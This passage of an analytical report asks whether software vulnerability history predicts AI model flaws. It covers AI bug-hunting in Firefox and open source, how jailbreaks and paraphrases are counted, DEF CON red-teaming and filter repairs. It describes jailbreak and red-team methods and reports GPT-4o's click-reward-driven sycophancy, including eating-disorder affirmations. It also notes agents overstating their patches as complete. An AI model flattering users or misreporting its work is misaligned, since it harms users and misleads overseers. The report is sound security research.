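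Not all flaws are like this. Meneely cites security experts who believe about half of all vulnerabilities are in a program's design, but his data contain few of those. Fixing a bad design can mean rewriting code that many other programs depend on. A fix that looks obvious may also be too narrow, as with the Stagefright patch, which left related flaws open.

Even an obvious fix needs somebody with the time to make it. By April 2014, OpenSSL had almost 1,500 open issues, and some bug reports had been open for years. More people looking for bugs would have lengthened that queue. The fix then has to reach users. Operators of the 100 most popular websites patched Heartbleed within 48 hours, but operators of less popular sites took longer.

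### How much of the law survives

Raymond's defenders can reply that Heartbleed doesn't refute him. He said that bugs are shallow given *enough* eyeballs, and OpenSSL didn't have enough. People did eventually find the flaw, and when many more people looked, they found dozens of others. Coding Horror accepts the law within limits, arguing that ten programmers at one company are unlikely to review their code as well as the whole world could.

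This defence works for the short form of the law, but if "enough" means however many people it takes, no surviving flaw can ever count against the law, and users can't rely on it to judge whether a particular program is safe. The defence doesn't work for the longer form, which says that people will characterise problems "quickly". Raymond meant this seriously, since he wrote that finding and fixing both "tend to happen rapidly", but they did not happen rapidly for security flaws in OpenSSL.

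A weaker version fits the evidence better: the more people with different skills deliberately search a program, the more flaws they will find, and they can usually fix the ones they find. This also applies to closed software when the vendor can persuade outsiders to search it. Publishing the code makes searching easier for defenders and attackers alike, and in Anderson's idealised model the two effects cancel.

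This version doesn't predict how soon the searchers will arrive or how many flaws they will miss. Popularity also matters only indirectly. Premise 2 is that search effort after release far exceeds the vendor's, which was doubtful for OpenSSL before 2014 even though it had a huge number of users.

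## What automated search found in well-tested code

Before 2014 hardly anyone was reading OpenSSL's code. By 2026 AI systems could read large amounts of similar code, guess where a mistake might be and run the program to check. Their arrival is a rough natural experiment, because search effort rose sharply within months while much of the code was years old. The bugs they found in that older code show what earlier testing had missed.

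The experiment is rough because nobody logged the hours of searching before or after, and the new searchers worked differently from the old ones. The new searchers resemble Brady and colleagues' second tester, so a burst of discoveries in 2026 is unsurprising, even in products whose regular testers had stopped finding much, and whether the burst fades matters more.

### A contest with a known answer

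In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep project found a previously unknown vulnerability in the database SQLite, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The first large test of automated search was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven teams built systems that found and patched flaws without human help. For the final in 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%.

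The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could also count the misses, which is impossible in a search of ordinary code. The 86% is the combined score of seven systems, and it may not apply to natural flaws.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. They supplied 11 patches for these, all for Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but that counts every success by every team, including repeated successes on the same flaw. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. A follow-up programme paid the finalists to work on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

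### A flaw from 1998

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they gave the model a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and had it focus on a different file in each run.

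It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The faulty code dates from 1998, when Ozment and Schechter's record of OpenBSD begins, so the flaw survived the whole period that they and later Shi and colleagues studied. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

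The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had already fuzzed heavily and written papers about fuzzing. It found this flaw and others over several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the 16-year-old flaw as critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

The OpenBSD result partly supports the claim that careful maintenance leaves fewer serious flaws. After a thousand runs on OpenBSD, the worst the model could do was cause a crash, whereas in FreeBSD, a related system, it found a flaw that gave an outsider complete control.

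### Firefox, searched again and again

Firefox has the best record of repeated searches. Early in 2026, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search the browser for vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports 22 catalogued vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Mozilla's engineers checked the reports, and according to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 described real bugs.

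Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 it fixed another 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) rates 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, more than in all of 2025, when it fixed 20 to 30 a month. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423, and fuzzing and other older methods had found only about 37. Two of the bugs whose details Mozilla published were 15 and 20 years old.

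A bug with a high rating may not be enough on its own for an attacker to take over the browser. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and does not usually try to build an attack. Firefox also confines web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws. The model's logs contain many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed earlier by changing the browser's design. That change removed a class of flaw, and it evidently worked against a model developed later.

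The discoveries show no clear sign of slowing yet. In May Mozilla wrote that it had not reached the end of the old bugs. Firefox 159, released in October, contained 167 security fixes, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits to OpenAI's tools. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and that the company had sent Mozilla suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some vulnerabilities may be counted in both figures.

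Mozilla has changed its release schedule and how it counts bugs, so the fall from 271 to 167 should not be read as a decline in discoveries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla has sped up its releases since September, so each one covers less time. Mozilla also used to group memory-safety bugs found by its own staff under one catalogue number, but now publishes an advisory for each. Three such group entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs.

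Each new search also used a different model, usually a stronger one, so the record can't show whether a single model, run month after month, would find fewer and fewer flaws. It would help to know how many of the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found Mozilla already had on file, because Geer's capture-recapture method needs that overlap. A count of previously unknown flaws leaves it out.

### Sparse or dense

Mozilla had fuzzed and reviewed Firefox for two decades, yet one model's first pass still found 180 flaws that Mozilla considered serious. The February search with Opus 4.6 had evidently missed most of them. Errata Security's 2016 view that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs now looks wrong for Firefox, at least for individual flaws.

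Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla says it has seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found, and takes this as a sign that there are no stranger, harder-to-find flaws. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on human work might well find the same kinds of flaw that humans do. Still, a large supply of flaws can be finite. If Firefox has a few thousand old flaws, Schneier's and Geer's "dense" case was right for people searching by hand in 2014 but may stop being right for anyone who can fix 400 a month.

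Rediscovery supports the same conclusion for some products. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, according to VulnCheck, a company called AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Garfinkel and Dafoe had suggested that automated tools might make such rediscoveries more common.

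### Finding outpaces fixing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that together they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks. Most of that total comes from the partners' own counts. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals for them. The May figures below for reports and patches come from a copy that Openwall (2026) preserved, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

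| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three, and the backlog tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. Thousands of other findings have not reached them. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but of the findings it sent for outside review, Anthropic had passed only 1,862 on to maintainers. It attributes this to limited capacity. It sent maintainers the other 3,225 reports without outside review.

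The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports describe bugs that maintainers will never fix because no attacker could reach them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that "confirmed" findings include duplicates and such bugs, and that the company lowered its November totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

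Readers may fairly question the figures because Anthropic sells the models and hired the firms that check the findings. Those firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Maintainers have been less impressed. Garrity recounts that of five reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated for severity, he found that Claude put 91.5% in the top two classes, while maintainers put only 51.3% there. Around the end of August, Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws, but Garrity could find only 202 in its public ledger.

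Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data "fishy" and objected to being asked to take them on trust. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered the details. That will show whether a given flaw was real, but it will reveal little about the tens of thousands of candidates that nobody has reviewed.

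### The load on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of this software. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, presumably counting only those already patched. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Maruccia reports in *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs* that some projects, including curl, discouraged or banned such submissions.

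Organisations that fix their own code have done much better. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, over twenty times the number Anthropic knew open-source maintainers had patched by then.

The strong reading of the software precedent is that people find serious flaws faster than developers can fix them. That therefore seems true at present for many volunteer projects but false for Firefox. It may be temporary even for the volunteer projects, because much of what the models are finding accumulated over decades, and a project has to fix that backlog only once.

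### Whether repairs hold

AI systems can also write patches, which might close the gap. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by having AI agents take turns attacking and repairing the same software. They used five test environments built on flaws with no public description or fix. The attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which it responded to a defending agent's changes to the code.

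The rules partly explain this lopsided score. The attacker could read the defender's patch, and it also won if the patch broke the program. The same agents continued from round to round, so a defender that had misunderstood a flaw could lose many times for the same reason. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail and warn against treating every attacker win as a successful bypass of a patch.

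Their other results are more mixed. After a defender had stopped the original attack, a different attack still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), though some of these tested unfinished work. On 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws, one AI system successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178, a second attacked 167 and repaired 120, and a third attacked 161 and repaired 175. The agents were poor judges of their own repairs. In the nonpublic environments, Heldt and colleagues could score 12 repairs that the agents had described as complete, and nine of those earned less than full marks.

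*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 11 patching agents. The best three stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. Their pass rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to about half when they also checked that the program still did its job. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause lay away from the point of the crash, so the agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix. Still, a maintainer who accepts such patches without careful review may end up with a program that no longer crashes on the original input but remains vulnerable.

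### Who gains

The best argument that AI models will help defenders more than attackers is that defenders can search code before release. Mozilla plans to have models scan each change as programmers submit it. Google estimates that new code in Android has the most flaws per line, so scanning new code should find the most flaws for the effort. Carlini and colleagues compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which became a standard defensive tool. They expect the same of models in the long run, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". Mozilla adds that attackers used to profit from flaws that only months of skilled human work could uncover. If a machine can find those flaws cheaply, the vendor can find them too.

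During the transition, attackers can compare the code before and after a patch, work out what the flaw was and attack people who have not updated. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can do this with Firefox patches. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits. Faster releases help Firefox users, whose browsers can update within days, but they don't protect devices whose owners never install updates.

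A clean scan before release also goes out of date. Anybody who scanned Firefox with Opus 4.6 in February and fixed everything it reported would still have shipped most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found by April. The vendor can scan again with each new model, but so can attackers once they have access to it. Early access, as in Project Glasswing, gives defenders a head start of some months. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports a warning from Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, that many open-source maintainers have neither early access nor the staff to use it.

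## What counts as a flaw in a language model

Mozilla could report that it had fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month because each bug was a mistake in the code that its engineers could check, correct and count. Flaws in a language model are much harder to count, yet premise 5, that AI models resemble software, depends on counting them. Nobody can tell whether people find a model's flaws faster than its developer repairs them, or whether the undiscovered flaws are running out, without first deciding what counts as one flaw.

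### The definition applied to a model

So far in this report, a vulnerability has meant a mistake in software that lets somebody violate a security policy. Programmers also expect to be able to trigger a vulnerability repeatedly and tell it apart from others.

A programmer could point to the code behind the Windows cursor flaw, but a model's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted by training, not written by a person. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explain that flaws in AI models generally arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes some of them hard to predict before training is complete. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different attacks.

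The security policy is also less exact. A user of an operating system either has permission to read a file or does not, but developers write their rules for models in ordinary language, and people can disagree about whether an answer breaks them. At the 2024 DEF CON exercise on the model OLMo, the judges found that the harm in an answer sometimes depended on why the user wanted it. Some content was illegal or taboo in one country and legal or even celebrated in another. Musser and colleagues note that sunglasses make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify the wearer, but wearing them is not obviously an attack.

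*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an acceptable error rate might instead serve as the policy for a system that sorts things into classes, and that an attacker would violate it by supplying inputs that are otherwise rare. Suppose a developer accepts that a model will comply with one in 10,000 harmful requests. An attacker who finds a wording that always works, and uses only that wording, succeeds every time, although the model has not changed. The policy therefore has to state which requests the rate covers. The paper warns that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about.

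Repeating a failure can be difficult too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a prompt works on 2% of attempts, a tester who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. A developer who then tries it five times to check the report has a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time. Some software flaws are also intermittent, but programmers can often confirm them by finding the cause in the code.

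A developer may also learn nothing new from a single failure. If the developer has already disclosed a 1% failure rate, a tester who tries 100 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten failures in 100 would be strong evidence of a different problem, since a 1% rate would produce that many in fewer than one in a million such tests. Both figures assume the tester chose the prompts before seeing the answers.

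Somebody also has to decide which answers are failures. Researchers who test thousands of prompts often give this job to another AI model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared its automated judge's verdicts with human labels and found that the judge counted too many answers as successful attacks. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the judge's attack success rate by its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people agreed with. If a judge marked 40% of answers as successful attacks and people agreed with three-quarters of those verdicts, the corrected rate would be 30%.

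### Are 1,000 paraphrases one flaw or 1,000?

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request, then produces 1,000 paraphrases of it, and all of them work. The tester could report one flaw or 1,000.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the catalogue numbers given to publicly known software vulnerabilities. Under these rules, two problems count as separate vulnerabilities if each can be fixed independently. If that is uncertain, they should share one number.

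A fuzzer may generate thousands of files that crash a program at the same line. Programmers count these crashes as one flaw because they know where the mistake is, and correcting that line stops every crash. If 1,000 prompts make a language model fail, they have only the prompts and no line of code that connects them.

The count then depends on how the developer responds, so nobody can know it before the repair. If the developer blocks each exact wording, the CVE rule counts 1,000 flaws because there are 1,000 separate fixes. If a new classifier stops 970 of the prompts, those count as one flaw, and the other 30 may be one more or 30 more. If retraining stops all 1,000, they count as one flaw. But the same retraining might also stop prompts that use an apparently unrelated method, and the two methods would then count as one flaw.

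Software can raise the same puzzle. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a program with endless modules, each with its own vulnerabilities. The paper argues that CVE's counting rules imply an infinite number of vulnerabilities, because researchers could find and fix the problems in each module separately. An obvious objection is that many of these vulnerabilities are copies of one template and so not really distinct. The same objection applies to paraphrases, but people can produce endless paraphrases in ordinary language without building a strange program.

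Counting can also go wrong in the other direction. Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if a known weakness of gradient descent, the standard method of training a model, received a CVE number. The weakness lets an attacker make an image classifier, for example, give the wrong answer. Because there was no known way to use the method securely, the rules at the time seemed to require a single CVE number covering every system trained with it. The weakness got the maximum severity score of 10 because the score had to reflect the worst case, such as a car crash. Several of the researchers and their colleagues thought the weakness belonged in a list of general types of mistake, alongside "buffer overflow", rather than one of individual vulnerabilities.

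The 1,000 paraphrases are probably most usefully counted as one flaw, reported with its success rate. If they are typical of what an attacker would write, 1,000 successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. The developer can judge from that rate how broad the weakness is, whereas the number 1,000 mostly reflects how many paraphrases the tester produced.

Changing what counts as one flaw can change the shape of a discovery curve. In the invented example below, testers discover one new jailbreak method in each of months 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 after a model's release. They also write 1,000 new successful prompts every month, and the developer fixes nothing.

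| Months since release | Successful prompts | Jailbreak methods | Types of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 5 | 1 |

Whether flaws appear to be running out depends on what counts as a flaw. If each prompt counts, the plot of discoveries is a straight line with no sign of depletion. If each method counts, discoveries slow down as the K/t law predicts, with one more for each doubling of time. If "the model can be jailbroken" counts as a single flaw, the supply appears to have run out in the first month.

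Estimates of how many flaws remain are just as sensitive to what counts as a flaw. Suppose two teams each find 1,000 successful prompts, with only one exact wording in common. If each wording counts as a flaw, capture-recapture, a technique Geer borrowed from biologists, would put the total at a million. If the teams count the methods their prompts use instead, and each has four with three in common, the estimate is about five.

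A count of successful prompts cannot support premise 4, because anyone with a paraphrasing tool can increase it. Methods are a better unit for studying depletion, though testers still have to judge when two methods are the same. A developer who wants to know how long the backlog will take to clear should count repairs, but none of these totals matter to an attacker who needs only one working prompt.

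### What the judges at DEF CON accepted

The organisers of the DEF CON exercise had to settle such questions in two days, with money at stake. In McGregor and colleagues' account, a flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. People can report a departure from a model's intended behaviour only if its developer has stated what that behaviour is, so the organisers wrote a new model card, a document describing what OLMo was for and how well it performed. They deliberately made its claims too ambitious to be true. Participants had to present evidence of a problem and show that it was important and contradicted the card.

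The 495 participants filed 200 reports, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage of review as insignificant. These reports usually gave an example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. In software security, one working demonstration is normally enough to prove a vulnerability. The judges wanted something closer to a small scientific study, with enough prompts to show a pattern. The system recorded every prompt and answer, which stopped participants from submitting only the failures. Spot checks found several arguments that did not match the data.

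This frustrated people with a background in security. One engineer submitted several single prompts that had produced harmful answers, and the judges rejected them. During the first day, the organisers introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 award for systematic failures. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and claim $50 for each. By the end of the day, the organisers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The engineer later demonstrated broader failures and earned $2,350 in all, including a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

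The $7,400 paid out included a $1,000 prize. The remaining $6,400 was enough for at most 12 awards of $500, so the judges probably accepted only a small share of the 200 reports as proof of a systematic failure. Anyone who cites the exercise as evidence of 200 flaws in OLMo is treating every claim as a confirmed flaw.

It was not always clear which part of the system had failed. Most reports concerned harmful content, which a separate model called WildGuard was supposed to filter. While reviewing these reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Some of the reported flaws may therefore have come from this configuration, and might not have occurred if the same two models had been connected more strictly.

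Another dispute was about the wording of the model card. A policy researcher noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented details. The danger was real, because lawyers had already submitted court papers containing cases made up by other language models. The judges accepted the point and changed the card to rule out legal advice, although another document, which the participants had not seen, already did so.

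The change to the model card removed the flaw, by the exercise's definition, without altering the model. This helps somewhat, because a careful user who reads the card will now avoid relying on OLMo for legal advice. But a developer could remove every flaw the same way by promising nothing. A definition based on stated intent works only if somebody also checks that the intent is reasonable.

### Jailbreaks, hidden capabilities and tendencies

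People who study a model after release can discover three kinds of things: jailbreaks, capabilities that nobody had managed to bring out before, and tendencies that appear only in ordinary use.

A jailbreak is the flaw most like a software vulnerability, because somebody deliberately defeats a protection that the developer built. Amazon researchers, for example, found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

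A hidden capability can come to light without any safeguard failing. The developer judges a model safe partly because it seemed unable to do something dangerous, and someone later shows that it can, perhaps by giving it better instructions or tools. The mistake is in the developer's assessment of the model.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) comes close to documenting such a case. It tested whether ten models, none at the frontier, could find real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. With additional context, each model found 71% to 100% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript programs, but only 16% to 62% of those in C. All ten models found 21 of the vulnerabilities, and none found 11 others. Less advanced models could evidently do some of the work that had drawn attention to stronger ones.

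This is not a clear example because the results do not show that the models' developers had looked for the ability and missed it. The researchers also knew that the code they chose contained a vulnerability, which somebody searching ordinary software would not know.

It can also be unclear whether a new ability belongs to the model or to the tools around it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) tested a small model on a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities. The system found all nine when its pipeline included hand-written starting inputs and pattern-matching rules, but confirmed none when those aids were switched off. Someone who saw only the first result would have credited the model with an ability that came mostly from the pipeline.

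Better tools can therefore reveal new dangers in a model that has not changed since its release. This happens to software too, and the CVE Program allows a new vulnerability number when faster computers make an old encryption method insecure. Spring and colleagues cite an analogy: buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented the aeroplane. But such cases are unusual in software, while developers of AI tools constantly look for ways to get more out of existing models. A developer's test of what a model can do may therefore go out of date even if it was sound at the time.

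### The tendency that OpenAI's tests missed

One flaw in GPT-4o in April 2025 was its tendency to be sycophantic. In an exchange reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, and the user didn't need a trick to get around a safeguard.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

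| Test | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Too little detail to reveal sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions by experts | Some thought the behaviour slightly off | Concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
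| Safety evaluations | Nothing that stopped the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process.

The user trial had a deeper weakness because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also been used to train the model. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several measures. This update added a reward based on users' clicks, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training would have encouraged it and the trial would then have counted it as an improvement. A larger trial with the same measure would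 have made OpenAI more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them. That harm would be hard to detect in a brief trial, however many people took part.

The case fits some parts of the definition of a vulnerability better than others. OpenAI's written policy on how its models should behave, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy. But no particular prompt triggered the problem, and one flattering answer would not have proved that it existed. The flaw was that flattering answers had become more common, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for how common they were before or after the update.

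It is also unclear how many flaws there were. OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This undid every change in the update at once, so we can't tell from it whether the sycophancy had one cause or several.

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The comparison fits the company's response. But nobody exploited the sycophancy to break into anything, so a catalogue using CVE's definition of a vulnerability would probably leave it out.

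### The case for treating model flaws as ordinary vulnerabilities

Some security researchers think these differences matter less than they seem to. They call a flaw a vulnerability if it lets somebody violate a security goal, such as keeping customers' data private. If a command makes a product leak that data, the vendor has a vulnerability to fix, whether the command exploited a database or a language model.

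Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found some support for this in AI vendors' published rules for reporting flaws. Where the rules described a flaw by the security goal it violated, vendors accepted reports of it in 29 of 32 cases. They accepted reports of jailbreaks in only 3 of 11 cases and of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, in 1 of 7. Spring and colleagues doubted whether the gradient-descent weakness should have a CVE number, but they concluded that it qualified for one under the CVE rules. The current rules forbid refusing a number solely because the product uses AI.

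This view is most convincing when a model can read private files or take actions for a user. The policy is then as exact as it is for other software, since the assistant either sent the file to a stranger or did not. The developer can count and test such failures without deciding what "harmful" means, although whether the model fails on a given attempt is still partly a matter of chance.

Harmful answers are harder to classify. A developer could make it a security goal that nobody gets help with a cyberattack, and then every jailbreak that produces such help would violate that goal. But the CVE rules also advise against counting it as a vulnerability when somebody bypasses a detection method known to be imperfect, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific mistake. A password check that accepts 1% of wrong passwords is broken, but a virus scanner that misses 1%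 of viruses may be working as well as expected. It is debatable which of the two a model's safeguards resemble. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and the remaining failures would not be a vulnerability by the virus-scanner standard.

Piao and colleagues suggest that the new thing about AI may be how much harm people expect vendors to prevent. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter. If that is right, the software record is a good guide to how often AI products will leak data or act without permission, but a much poorer guide to how often they will give harmful advice or flatter users, because software vendors never counted those as flaws.

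## Whether a model can be patched

A developer that agrees its model has a flaw may still be unable to remove it cleanly. To repair software, a programmer finds the faulty code, changes it, tests that nothing else has broken and sends the patch to users. Delivery was slow for the Windows cursor flaw, but it is quick for a hosted model, which the developer can change for everyone at once. A bad change reaches users just as easily, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. The hard steps for a model are finding the cause of the flaw, changing it and testing that nothing else has broken.

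### Repairing without a diagnosis

Developers usually can't tell which of a model's billions of numbers produced a harmful answer, so they change its behaviour without locating the cause. They can train the model further on examples of the failure, rewrite its system prompt or add a filter. Retraining the main model is expensive, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so companies increasingly add a separate filter, which can be far smaller than the model it protects.

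Engineers can sometimes find a fault in a filter's design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. An older system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. After further testing exposed weaknesses, Anthropic tried a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together, then redesigned the system twice more to reduce the computation it needed. Testers attacked each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

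| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The repair probably worked, but the evidence from the final version alone is weak. At the older design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The eight vulnerabilities found in about a million queries across the three newer systems are stronger evidence, although Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between some rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the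 two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first version refused 0.38% of real traffic. The final version refuses 0.05%. Most of that drop did not come from the redesign, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused is lower.

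### Blocking attacks that resemble the last one

A developer who has seen one jailbreak wants to block similar ones too. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single example is enough. They took one successful prompt from each of six known attack methods and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar prompts per method. They then used these to retrain a filter that checks users' requests. They tried this with three models, including GPT-4o.

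The retrained filter cut the success rate of new prompts from the same methods by 99.6%. Against altered versions of the methods, which the filter had not seen, it cut the rate by 93.6%. After an update without the generated prompts, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% after an update with them. Another defence, which used text patterns written to match the known attacks, did well on those attacks but much worse on the altered ones.

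A 15-fold reduction may not stop a persistent attacker. Suppose an altered method worked 30% of the time before the update and works 2% of the time afterwards. Someone who tries 100 independent prompts still has an 87% chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues also chose their alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the updated defence. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the researchers measured this with prompts from the same collection as the harmless prompts they had used to train the filter.

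Later work tried to automate the whole cycle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when it receives unusual prompts. After repeated updates, its median F1 score on familiar kinds of prompt was 85%, five points above the best competitor. A filter's F1 score falls when it misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates its records of known attacks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, partly from public datasets.

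Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used their system to update its commercial filter since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it all by hand. In the first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

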